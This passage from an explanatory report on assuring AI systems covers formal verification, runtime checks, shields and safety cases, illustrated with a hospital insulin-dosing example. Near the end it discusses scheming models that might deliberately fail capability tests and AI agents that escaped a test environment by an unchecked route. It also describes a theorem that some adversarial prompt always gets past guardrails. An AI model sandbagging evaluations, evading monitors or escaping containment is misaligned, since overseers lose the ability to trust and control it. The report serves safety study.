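Interval methods use no knowledge of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tried to use such knowledge, which they got from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a network has learned. They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list. There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, so they could prove a model's exact accuracy by testing it on every one. But each extra number multiplies the number of lists by 64.

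The models had learned to pay most attention to the largest number and copy it. A proof can use this by bounding how much attention could go to smaller numbers and checking whether that could change the answer, without running the model on every list. One such proof guaranteed an accuracy of over 98% on average, when the true accuracy was about 99.9%. Shorter proofs guaranteed less, about 83% in one case. The guarantees were tighter when the explanation behind them matched the model better, so a proof also tests whether researchers have understood the model.

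Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues did the same for networks that combine pairs of permutations, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). Their method took a third as long as trying every pair, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Explanations from earlier research were too incomplete to guarantee anything useful.

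Gross and colleagues identified an obstacle to extending this to large models. Every explanation leaves small errors, and a proof has to allow for the worst case. If 100 parts of a model each leave an unexplained error of 0.01, and the errors are random, they will typically add up to about 0.1. Without information about the errors' directions, a proof has to allow for a total of 1, which would occur if they all pointed the same way.

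Later work on GPT-2 has proved narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified 47.9% of one type of claim about attention in the model's second layer, for very small changes to the input, while CROWN certified only 0.2%. Ladner and Althoff studied the simplified networks that researchers use as stand-ins for parts of a language model because their features are easier to interpret. Swapping one word for a synonym could change most of the 20 most active features in a stand-in for GPT-2. A new training method reduced the proven limit on how far the stand-in could differ from the model by about 90%, but they could still guarantee stability for only two or three of the 20 features. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since 21% of such swaps changed the word it predicted next.

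### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some researchers argue that proofs of safety for advanced AI are impossible in principle, often citing a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose a procedure could determine whether any given program ever outputs a dose above 10. To find out whether a program ever finishes, someone could write a new program that runs it and then outputs 11. The new program would output a dose above 10 only if the original finished, so the procedure would reveal whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

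Rice's theorem is about a single procedure that handles every program, so the hospital could still prove that its ceiling program never outputs more than 10 units. The theorem also allows for a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know", and a developer can redesign a program until the verifier succeeds. Katz and colleagues' result implies that a procedure exists for verifying a single pass through a ReLU network, so Rice's theorem is not the obstacle there, although the procedure may be far too slow. The theorem is more relevant to an AI agent that can write and run programs with no time limit, so *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues for designing AI systems that always halt.

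*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) goes further and calls verifying such a system a structural impossibility. For machines with finite memory, it relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether that statement is true of all finite structures. This theorem, too, covers every statement and every size at once. A particular computer has a fixed amount of memory and so a finite number of states, which a verifier could in principle check one by one. Checking them all is impossible in practice, since even 64 bytes of memory have about $10^{154}$ states, but a good design can make most of those checks unnecessary.

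A more recent theorem concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden requests to an AI system. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), Apostol Vassilev argues that for any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt will get past them. The argument makes these assumptions:

- The system has learned something that its operator's policy forbids it to reveal.
- It accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power.
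- A guardrail is a checker that establishes facts about prompts by verifying proofs.
- Anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text, so there are infinitely many forbidden prompts.

A second version covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt but still accept far more prompts than anyone could test.

The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses statements of the form "no program of $n$ bits or fewer outputs this prompt". Suppose a checker could verify such a statement for a very large $n$. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one that the checker accepted, and output the prompt. For an $n$ of one million, that program needs only about 20 bits to store $n$, plus a fixed amount of code, so it would be shorter than $n$ bits, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore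 can't verify such statements for large $n$, even though many of them are true.

The unprovable facts are about the lengths of programs, so they don't show that a harmful prompt must get through. A filter that blocks everything stops every harmful prompt, and so does one that accepts only 50 approved questions. Neither needs a proof about program lengths. But Vassilev defines an aligned system as one that also answers acceptable prompts, and these filters would reject most of them. It is more plausible that a harmful prompt must get through when a system has to respond to whatever people write, though mainly because attackers keep succeeding, as in tests Vassilev cites where prompt attacks on AI agents almost always worked.

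NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026. It concluded that operators cannot secure an AI system once and then leave it alone, and that they should keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails as they find them, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The theorem provides no method for finding a prompt that works, so defenders can still try to make the search require more resources than attackers have. It also does not rule out proofs about what happens after an attack succeeds, such as the one about the ceiling program.

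### What people can specify and what they want

People who ask an AI system for medical advice want the advice to be harmless, and local robustness is a poor substitute for that. "Take 4 units" and "take 40 units" differ by one character, but a system that treated them alike would be dangerous. Two sentences can also have the same meaning without sharing any words.

One way around this is to define the property by examples. The verification competition includes two small sentence classifiers, one for medical questions to chatbots. The researchers who proposed them generated rephrasings of each sentence, used a language model to convert each rephrasing into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. Verification tools then try to prove or refute that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The best tools settled all 1,080 such claims, proving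 418 and refuting 662. But a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rephrasing may fall outside the box.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to three classifiers that detect toxic text. They drew boxes around the internal representations of 10,000 toxic examples and checked only the last step of each classifier. For each classifier, they proved that some point in a box would be classified as harmless. They could not turn those points back into text, so it is unknown whether any real message would get through. For the largest classifier, based on a model with 8 billion parameters, a single box drawn around 9,900 of the examples contained only 23% of the toxic examples held back for testing. A proof about that box would leave out most of what people mean by "toxic", and the researchers learned how much only by testing.

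Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying how the whole system should behave instead of how the network should. It is hard to define a pedestrian but easy to require that a car keep a minimum distance from every object. The hospital could similarly require that no patient's blood sugar ever falls below 4 millimoles per litre. To prove that, it would need a mathematical description of how patients respond to insulin. It could also check each dose as the model recommends it, without proving anything about the network.

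The dosing model has a dozen inputs, all of them measured quantities, so the hospital can at least state some properties of the kind that Katz and colleagues proved for aircraft. With the vendor's help, it tries to prove three of them for all adult patients:

- If blood sugar is below 4, the model recommends no insulin.
- If blood sugar is higher and nothing else changes, the recommended dose is not lower.
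- If the blood-sugar reading changes by 0.1, the dose changes by at most half a unit.

Within an hour, the verifier proves the claims about low blood sugar and small changes. It refutes the remaining claim by finding a patient whose recommended dose falls from 8 units to 6 when the reading rises from 31 to 32. The training data contained few readings that high. The hospital decides that doctors will set the dose for any reading above 30, and the verifier proves the claim for readings of 30 or below. A model that never recommended any insulin would also have all three properties, so the hospital still depends on its test of 47,400 records for evidence that the doses are right.

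## Checking an AI system's actions instead of the system

The hospital has proved a few properties of the dosing model, but not that its doses are right. Another approach is to leave the model unverified and check each output before it can do harm, as the ceiling program already does. Such a check works just as well if the model can tell a test from real use or contains hidden triggers.

This approach works best when checking an answer is easier than finding one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a faster one. They can let the fast program sort the list, check in one pass that the result is in order, and use the slow program if the check fails or the fast one takes too long. An empty list would also pass this check, so a verified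 component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. The final list is then correct no matter who or what sorts it.

### Programs that come with a proof

Operating systems sometimes run other people's code in their core, where one faulty program can crash the whole machine. In 1997, George Necula proposed in *Proof-Carrying Code* that whoever supplies the code should also supply a proof that it is safe. The method has four steps:

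1. The user publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read.
2. The supplier writes the program, proves that it follows the policy, and sends the program and the proof together.
3. The user's computer works out from the program itself what has to be true for it to be safe, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that.
4. If the check succeeds, the user can run the program any number of times without checking it again.

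The third step prevents a supplier from sending a valid proof about some other program. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the proof will usually no longer fit. If it still fits, the altered program is safe too. The user therefore has to trust the policy and the tools that check the program against it, but not the supplier or the software that found the proof. The core of Necula's proof checker needs only a couple of pages of code.

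Necula tried the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. His filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in a widely used system that checked memory accesses while each filter ran. But the proofs covered only safety, so a filter that discarded every message would also have passed.

Necula doubted that people could produce such proofs for programs of a realistic size. AI has made this much easier, as Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries show. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the British research funding agency ARIA, David Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests. A program can pass ten tests by storing the ten expected answers, but that won't help it pass a proof checker.

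### A simple controller in reserve

A neural network that flies an aircraft usually cannot supply a proof with each command, and often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. The Simplex design, which Sha developed, pairs a complex controller with a simple, trusted one. A monitor allows a command only if the simple controller could still keep the system safe afterwards, so nobody has to know whether the command is the right one.

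Suppose an AI system is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a wall, and the trusted controller can only brake, which takes 40 metres. Every second, the monitor calculates where the next command would leave the car. When the wall is 65 metres away, another second at the same speed would leave 45 metres, so the monitor allows it. One more second would leave only 25 metres, so the monitor hands control to the trusted controller, which stops the car 5 metres from the wall. A monitor that intervened only when the next command would cause a crash would act too late.

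The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight software is complex, but its secondary controller uses the much simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple one or the monitor, and that the simple controller always runs in time and works despite the faults they have planned for. Sha also describes a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. Nobody can verify how a patient in pain will behave, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. The insulin pump should likewise be safe whatever the dosing model recommends.

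### Shields for learned controllers

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. A shield is a component that replaces such a controller's unsafe actions with safe ones. *Follow the STARs* (2025) defines a shield as intervening only when the system would otherwise be certain to violate its specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to generate shields automatically from a specification and a simplified model of the surroundings, without knowledge of how the controller works.

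*PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield on a simulated rescue robot. The robot had 500 steps to find six people in a building where fires were spreading. If the shield rejected a move, a cautious planning program chose another. The team ran each controller on the same 250 maps. They counted each collision with a wall or a person as one harm event, and dangerous ground could cause further harm events.

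| Controller | Runs in which it found everyone | Collisions per run | Harm events per run | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 43% | 117.7 | 175.8 | 12 ms |
| Learned, with shield | 30% | 0 | 12.0 | 40 ms |
| Learned, with shield, and the cautious planner takes over if the robot is stuck | 40% | 0 | 12.1 | 53 ms |
| Ordinary planning program, no learning | 94% | 0.2 | 6.5 | 274 ms |

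The shield replaced about 37% of the robot's moves. It prevented every collision, but the robot found everyone less often. Letting the cautious planner take over when the robot was stuck recovered most of that loss, and the remaining difference between 40% and 43% could easily be chance. But the ordinary planning program did far better than any version of the learned controller, and caused less harm than the shielded versions. The shield made the learned controller safer, but it still performed poorly, so the shield would be worth using only where 274 milliseconds is too long to wait for a decision.

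The absence of collisions shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1.2% of such runs would include one, but it doesn't prove that none would. A check also depends on how accurate its sensors are. In another of the team's experiments, a planner with built-in safety margins hit no walls or people in 250 runs at each of three lower levels of sensor error, but hit a wall or person in 9 of 250 runs at the highest level.

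The fallback can fail too. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a shield for a drone flying among trees. On 36 test missions, the shield cut crashes from 27 to 9, but it was flying the drone in 7 of those 9. The developers had used these missions to improve the shield, so it may do worse on new ones.

### Theorems from an unreliable source

Machine-checked mathematics is the clearest case in which people can rely on an output without trusting the system that produced it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that the infinitely many nontrivial zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. It has important consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read in a day. Yet the next day, the people who maintain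 Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in it in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People could check the proof without knowing how often Claude makes mistakes. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one Mathlib calls the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

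People still had to judge whether Mathlib's statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If the statement had covered only the first trillion zeros, a valid proof would have added little, because computers had already checked those. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined the statement carefully, which is feasible because it is short. People also had to decide that the axioms were acceptable and the checkers sound.

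Mathematicians did not have to understand the proof to have good reason to believe the theorem. Two days after the proof's release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft explanation, but it still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove, so they could not yet fully explain why the theorem was true.

### When a check can replace trust in the model

A check removes the need to trust a model only if three conditions hold. The check has to cover every way the model could cause harm. Someone has to be able to define unsafe outputs in terms the checker can apply. And when the checker rejects an output, a safe alternative has to be available in time.

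Mathematics meets all three conditions. When people rely on Lean, a false theorem can mislead them only if the checker accepts it. A proof is invalid if it breaks any of a fixed list of rules. If the checker rejects a proof, the problem just stays open longer.

The insulin case meets them only in part. The model's doses reach the pump through the ceiling program, but if the model's recommendation also appears on a screen, a nurse may read "80 units" and inject that dose by hand. If the limit depended on the patient's recorded weight and the model could edit the record, it could raise its own limit. The hospital therefore hides unchecked recommendations from staff and prevents the model from changing records. AI agents that run programs are harder to contain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got out of their test environment by a route that nobody was checking.

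An unsafe dose is also hard to define. Suppose, again for illustration, that a patient's blood sugar is 16 millimoles per litre, the target is 7, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 3. The patient needs 3 units, but the ceiling program would still allow 9, enough to lower blood sugar by 27.

Doses that each look right can do the same harm together. Insulin takes hours to work, so half an hour after the patient receives 3 units, the reading may still be close to 16. If the model ignores the earlier dose and recommends 3 more units, and another 3 half an hour later, the patient gets 9 units within an hour, which is well below the program's limit of 20 in four hours.

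The hospital can add a check that predicts the effect of each dose, counting any insulin still working, and rejects doses that would take blood sugar below 5. This patient could then receive at most 3.6 units, whether in one dose or several. But the prediction assumes that a unit lowers blood sugar by 3. If the patient has been exercising and a unit lowers it by 4, those 3.6 units would take it down to 1.6, which is dangerously low. The check also misses doses that are too small. A better check would need more information about each patient. Even a complete check is simple for sorting, but a dosing check that could identify exactly the right dose would make the model unnecessary.

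Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found similar problems with simulated patients. They trained eight kinds of controller to recommend insulin and meals, using one patient from each group, and tested them on other patients. The simulator already enforced a maximum dose, a limit of eight doses a day and an hour's gap between doses. Even so, seven of the eight controllers did worse on the new patients, keeping their blood sugar in the healthy range 74–78% of the time, compared with 83–89% for the training patients. The eighth did badly on both sets of patients.

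A shield that predicted blood sugar over the next two hours usually helped. For one controller, it raised the time blood sugar stayed in the target range from about 82% to 95% among patients with type 2 diabetes who used pumps. A shield with fixed rules often made things worse. When blood sugar was very high, it forced a large dose of insulin, which could push blood sugar too low. It then forced the patient to eat, which sent blood sugar back up.

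Kwon and colleagues also proved a guarantee for their predictive shield. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast is never too high by more than $\varepsilon$. If the shield permits only doses whose forecast stays at least $\varepsilon$ above the danger level, then real blood sugar stays above that level with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof is short, and nearly all the doubt is about whether the forecasts are that accurate for a new patient. The guarantee also assumes that the shield forbids risky doses, but the shield they tested only makes them less likely. At its mildest setting, it cuts the odds of such a dose about 150-fold.

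The hospital also needs a better fallback. The ceiling program currently sends 10 units if the model recommends 80. But a recommendation of 80 suggests an error, such as a mistyped weight, so there is little reason to think that 10 is right. Sending nothing is not safe for long either, because the patient's blood sugar may keep rising. The hospital changes the program to hold any rejected dose and call a nurse, who has 15 minutes to work out the dose by hand. If the checks reject one dose in 20, nurses will get a manageable ten calls a day, but the model would save them much less time if the checks rejected half of all doses.

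### Open-ended advice

The hospital also considers letting a language model answer questions from patients who have gone home. One patient writes that her blood sugar is 3.2, she feels shaky, and it is time for her evening insulin. She needs sugar straight away, and more insulin now could kill her.

A checker could read every answer before the user sees it, but the harm would come from what she then does with an insulin pen, which no software controls. She might also combine several answers that are harmless separately.

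No one can write down which answers are unsafe, either. "Take your usual dose" is good advice on most evenings but dangerous on this one. A filter that blocked any dose above 10 units would still allow "take twice as much as yesterday". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* acknowledges that a shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. For medical advice, that model would have to cover medicine, the patient's condition and the many ways to phrase the same instruction.

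Refusing to answer is not a safe fallback, because she may inject the insulin anyway. Telling her to call an ambulance would be safer for her, but if the system gave that reply whenever an answer failed the check, ambulances might arrive late for people who needed them.

A second language model could review each answer and would probably catch many of the bad ones. The hospital would then have to find out how often the reviewer is wrong, and whether it tends to miss the mistakes the first model makes.

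## Combining proofs with statistical evidence

The hospital has tested the dosing model on 47,400 records and can say with 95% confidence that it gets fewer than one adult dose in 10,000 badly wrong. It also has a proof that the ceiling program never requests more than 10 units at once. (These numbers are again illustrative.) The required reliability is a probability, so to use both pieces of evidence the hospital has to assign a probability to the proof's conclusion. That probability is less than 1 because the proof may rest on a mistake.

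### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose experts calculate that some catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of the catastrophe if the experts' argument is sound. The overall chance also has to allow for a flawed argument:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{sound}) \times P(\text{catastrophe if sound}) + P(\text{flawed}) \times P(\text{catastrophe if flawed})$$

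Suppose the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening if the argument is seriously flawed. The chance that both happen is then one in a million, so the overall chance of catastrophe is about a thousand times what the experts calculated. If they refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the overall chance would still be about one in a million.

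To defend a figure close to one in a billion, the experts would need reason to think that the chance of the catastrophe is at most about one in a million even if their argument is wrong. That reason has to come from outside the argument.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cite studies in which hospital staff got about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

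One of their examples is a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared that it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw when the collider had been running for five years. The argument treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the collider had probably been safe all along, even though the original argument hadn't justified its figure.

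Any argument might be flawed, which limits how low a figure it can justify alone, but adding a second, independent argument can justify a much lower one. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall chance in the example above falls to about two in a billion.

Formal verification reduces some kinds of flaw much more than others. Ord and colleagues divide flaws into those in the background theory, the model of the particular situation and the calculation. Suppose the theory is adequate with probability 0.9999, the model with probability 0.999 and a calculation done by hand with probability 0.99. The argument then has a 1.1% chance of being flawed. A proof checker could almost eliminate calculation errors, which would reduce that chance to 0.11%, but further checking of the calculation would reduce it very little. The hospital's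 mistake about whether the pump counts in tenths of a unit would be a flaw in the model.

### A tested component backed by one that may be perfect

The second term of the formula depends on what happens when the proof fails. At the hospital, a faulty ceiling program does no harm unless the model recommends too much, and the hospital has measured how rarely the model goes wrong. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine that measured rate with the probability that the program is faulty.

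The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main system ran about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. Its designers had to show only that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call such a component "possibly perfect". A perfect component will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs. A program with a valid proof may still be imperfect if its specification is wrong.

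Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model recommends more than 10 units for a given dose when it should not, and $p_B$ the probability that the ceiling program is imperfect, meaning that there is some recommendation for which it would let more than 10 units through. An overdose of more than 10 units requires the model to fail and the ceiling program to miss it, which can happen only if the program is imperfect. Therefore

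$$P(\text{overdose}) \le P(\text{model fails and program is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

The test covers all badly wrong doses, so $p_A$ is at most one in 10,000. If $p_B$ is one in 1,000, the probability of an overdose above the ceiling is at most one in 10 million per dose. To show that by testing alone, the hospital would need 30 million doses without such an overdose, which would take about 411 years on the ward.

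The last step of the calculation assumes that, for given values of $p_A$ and $p_B$, the model's failure on a particular dose is independent of whether the program is imperfect. This is reasonable because whether the program has a fault was settled before the patient arrived, so learning that the model has just failed on a difficult record does not make a fault in the program more likely.

The same reasoning does not work for two ordinary failure rates. Suppose the hospital knew only that the ceiling program fails once in 1,000 doses. Those failures might include every dose on which the model fails, perhaps because corrupted records confuse both. Both would then fail once in 10,000 doses, and the ceiling program would be useless as a backup. In general, the probability that two components both fail is

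$$p_A \times p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

where $p_B$ is now a failure rate, and the covariance measures how far the two components find the same inputs difficult. For the earlier pair of dosing models that failed only on the same 1% of records, the product was one in 100 million and the covariance about one in a million. Testers rarely know the covariance, and they can't work it out from the two failure rates.

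The result also covers only overdoses above 10 units. For badly wrong doses below that limit, the proof does not change the failure rate estimated from the test.

### Where the probability of a flaw comes from

The hospital measured the model's failure rate, but the one in 1,000 probability that the ceiling program has a fault is a judgement. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) interpret this kind of probability as a frequency. They imagine an urn containing every program that similar teams might write for the same task with the same methods. The probability of imperfection is the share of those programs that have a fault. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below one in 1,000, someone would have to examine about 3,000 of the programs and find no faults, and nobody has such a record. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from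 one in 100 to one in 10,000 credible but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

Testing can't fill the gap completely, because a perfect program and one that fails once in a trillion uses will look the same in tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest claiming only that a program is "quasi-perfect", meaning that it will probably never fail in its working life.

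Some mistakes also defeat both components at once. If the pump counts in whole units, a correct recommendation of 3 units becomes 30, and neither a good model nor a proved ceiling program will prevent it. Littlewood and Rushby add a term $C$ for the probability of such a common fault:

$$P(\text{overdose}) \le C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B$$

They suggest setting $C$ at one in 100,000, because British nuclear assessors do not accept claims of a lower probability for common faults. The hospital adopts that figure after an engineer has measured what the pump delivers. The bound on the probability of an overdose then rises from one in 10 million to about one in 99,000, and common faults account for 99% of it. Reducing $p_B$ to one in a million would hardly change the bound, so the hospital should spend its remaining effort on the pump, the cartridges and the sensors.

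An Airbus A340 had a common fault of this kind in 2005. Two of its engines stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft was using the one that its software rated healthier, but that computer could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the designers had set the aircraft to suppress its warning unless both computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

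A backup can also do harm by intervening when it should not. In 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 followed its specification when it treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset. The aircraft really was rolling that fast because it had stalled, and the reset blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover.

### Joining claims, arguments and evidence

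These calculations cover one type of failure, but the hospital has to decide about the whole system. A safety case sets out everything the decision depends on. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model gets at most one adult dose in 10,000 badly wrong". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim.

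The hospital's main claim is that patients get at most one badly wrong dose in 10,000. It rests on five smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Kind | Main doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate enough for adults | One failure in 47,400 records | Measurement | Specialists may misjudge doses | A second specialist reviews disagreements |
| It behaves the same on the ward as in tests | No differences in 30,000 live records | Measurement | Those records list past doses that nurses chose | None yet |
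| The ceiling program never requests more than 10 units at once | Machine-checked proof | Proof | The specification may omit something | Three people review it, and an engineer tries broken versions |
| The pump delivers what the program requests | An engineer measures its output | Measurement | Someone may load the wrong insulin | The pump scans each cartridge |
| Nothing else can cause a badly wrong dose | Staff review the whole process | Judgement | They may have missed something | None yet |

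The last claim is easy to leave out, but without it the other four could all be true and the main claim false. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter form of safety case that makes such claims explicit. In many existing safety cases, the smaller claims only suggest that the larger one is true. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to imply it wherever possible, so that any remaining doubt has to be about a particular claim or piece of evidence.

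They also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure they recommend is

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

where $p$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $q$ is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is near 1 for strong evidence and near 0 for worthless evidence. Suppose the vendor gives a demonstration that would go well 90% of the time with a good model and 80% of the time with a bad one. A successful demonstration scores only 0.06. A model that fails once in 100,000 doses would pass the hospital's test 92% of the time, while one that fails once in 10,000 would pass 5% of the time, so passing scores about 0.9.

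Bloomfield and Rushby call a reason to doubt the case a "defeater". It may show that the evidence is too weak or be evidence that a claim is false. The people making the case have to record each defeater and then show that it is mistaken, change the system or the case to deal with it, or openly accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a claim that monitoring detects all new cyberattacks within a day. The paper suggests that if monitoring would catch every attack but might sometimes take longer, this doubt may be minor enough to accept. It also notes that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how much doubt is too much, so whoever decides about deployment has to set one.

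Small doubts add up. If a case depends on 20 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the probability that they are all true is only 82%. If the claims may not be independent, adding the 1% doubts shows that this probability is at least 80%. More elaborate methods exist, but Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 of them and found that every one could produce implausible results.

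Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar rule, which multiplies the claims and adds the doubts, for a tested component with a possibly perfect backup. The hospital is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below one in 10,000. If it is also 99% confident that $p_B$ is below one in 1,000, it can be at least 94% confident that their product is below one in 10 million. The rule works even if the hospital's beliefs about $p_A$ and $p_B$ are related, but it still doesn't account for common faults.

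### What Bloomfield and Rushby think of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can assure a learned component to a very high standard. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that testing is not enough when people need very high confidence, and that engineers must also understand how the critical parts work. Nobody understands a large neural network that well. A driverless car, for example, relies on a learned system to build a picture of its surroundings, and *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) holds that nobody can assure the accuracy of that picture.

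In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) conclude that developers should aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". This means designing the rest of the system to stay safe when the AI component fails. The hospital has done this for doses above 10 units. For smaller errors it still relies on the model, which is defensible because testing can establish a failure rate of one in 10,000, though not one in a billion. Their advice is harder to follow when nobody can build a suitable check, as with the language model that answers patients' questions.

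### Safety cases for frontier models

Google DeepMind published an early safety case for a frontier model in 2025. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Mary Phuong and colleagues reasoned that to do serious harm this way, a model needs both stealth, the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness, an understanding of itself and its surroundings. They gave models five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that current models did not have enough of either.

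The evidence in this case comes from measurement, but the conclusion depends on the judgement that a model which fails these tests could not scheme successfully in real life. That judgement is questionable because a model that recognised the tests might fail them deliberately. The human scores used for comparison were also noisy, and on two of the five stealth tasks the comparison with people gave the opposite result.

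Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to reuse DeepMind's case for an invented company, RobotCorp. RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people and wants an agent based on DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write their software. Over 12 weeks, team members played the safety experts who build the case and the manager who has to rely on it. They found three obstacles:

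- DeepMind's claim was about use inside Google and assumed Google's oversight. A customer who buys the model does not get that oversight with it.
- The claim ruled out only severe harm, which the team took to mean more than \$1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below \$10 million.
- DeepMind's researchers and outside reviewers had raised objections that nobody had answered.

The team therefore added its own controls, such as monitoring the agent's code and making the robots resistant to faults in it. Its new case listed 18 defeaters, and the team rated six of them high in severity. One was that the agent might do harm faster than people could respond. The team had set a target of one in 10,000 but had not justified that figure, and it had no evidence yet that the controls worked. It eventually changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in developing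 the controls. For now, RobotCorp's case rests almost entirely on judgement.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that AI developers should give customers safety cases for their models, as component makers do in other safety-critical industries. Each safety case would state the conditions under which its claims hold, the known ways the model can fail, and test results in a usable form. Bloomfield helped create the method used in the trial, and Barrett had led a review of DeepMind's case, so neither was neutral. But the mismatch in oversight would be a problem for any customer, whatever method they used.

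Anthropic has published risk reports that make a similar argument. In its pilot report on sabotage (2025), mainly about Claude Opus 4, Anthropic argued that the model probably had no consistent harmful goals, and that even if it did, it had little ability to act on them without being caught. It concluded that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion, though not with every part of the argument. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 adds more measurements, including those from the 4,100 simulated sessions and the monitoring of real work described earlier.

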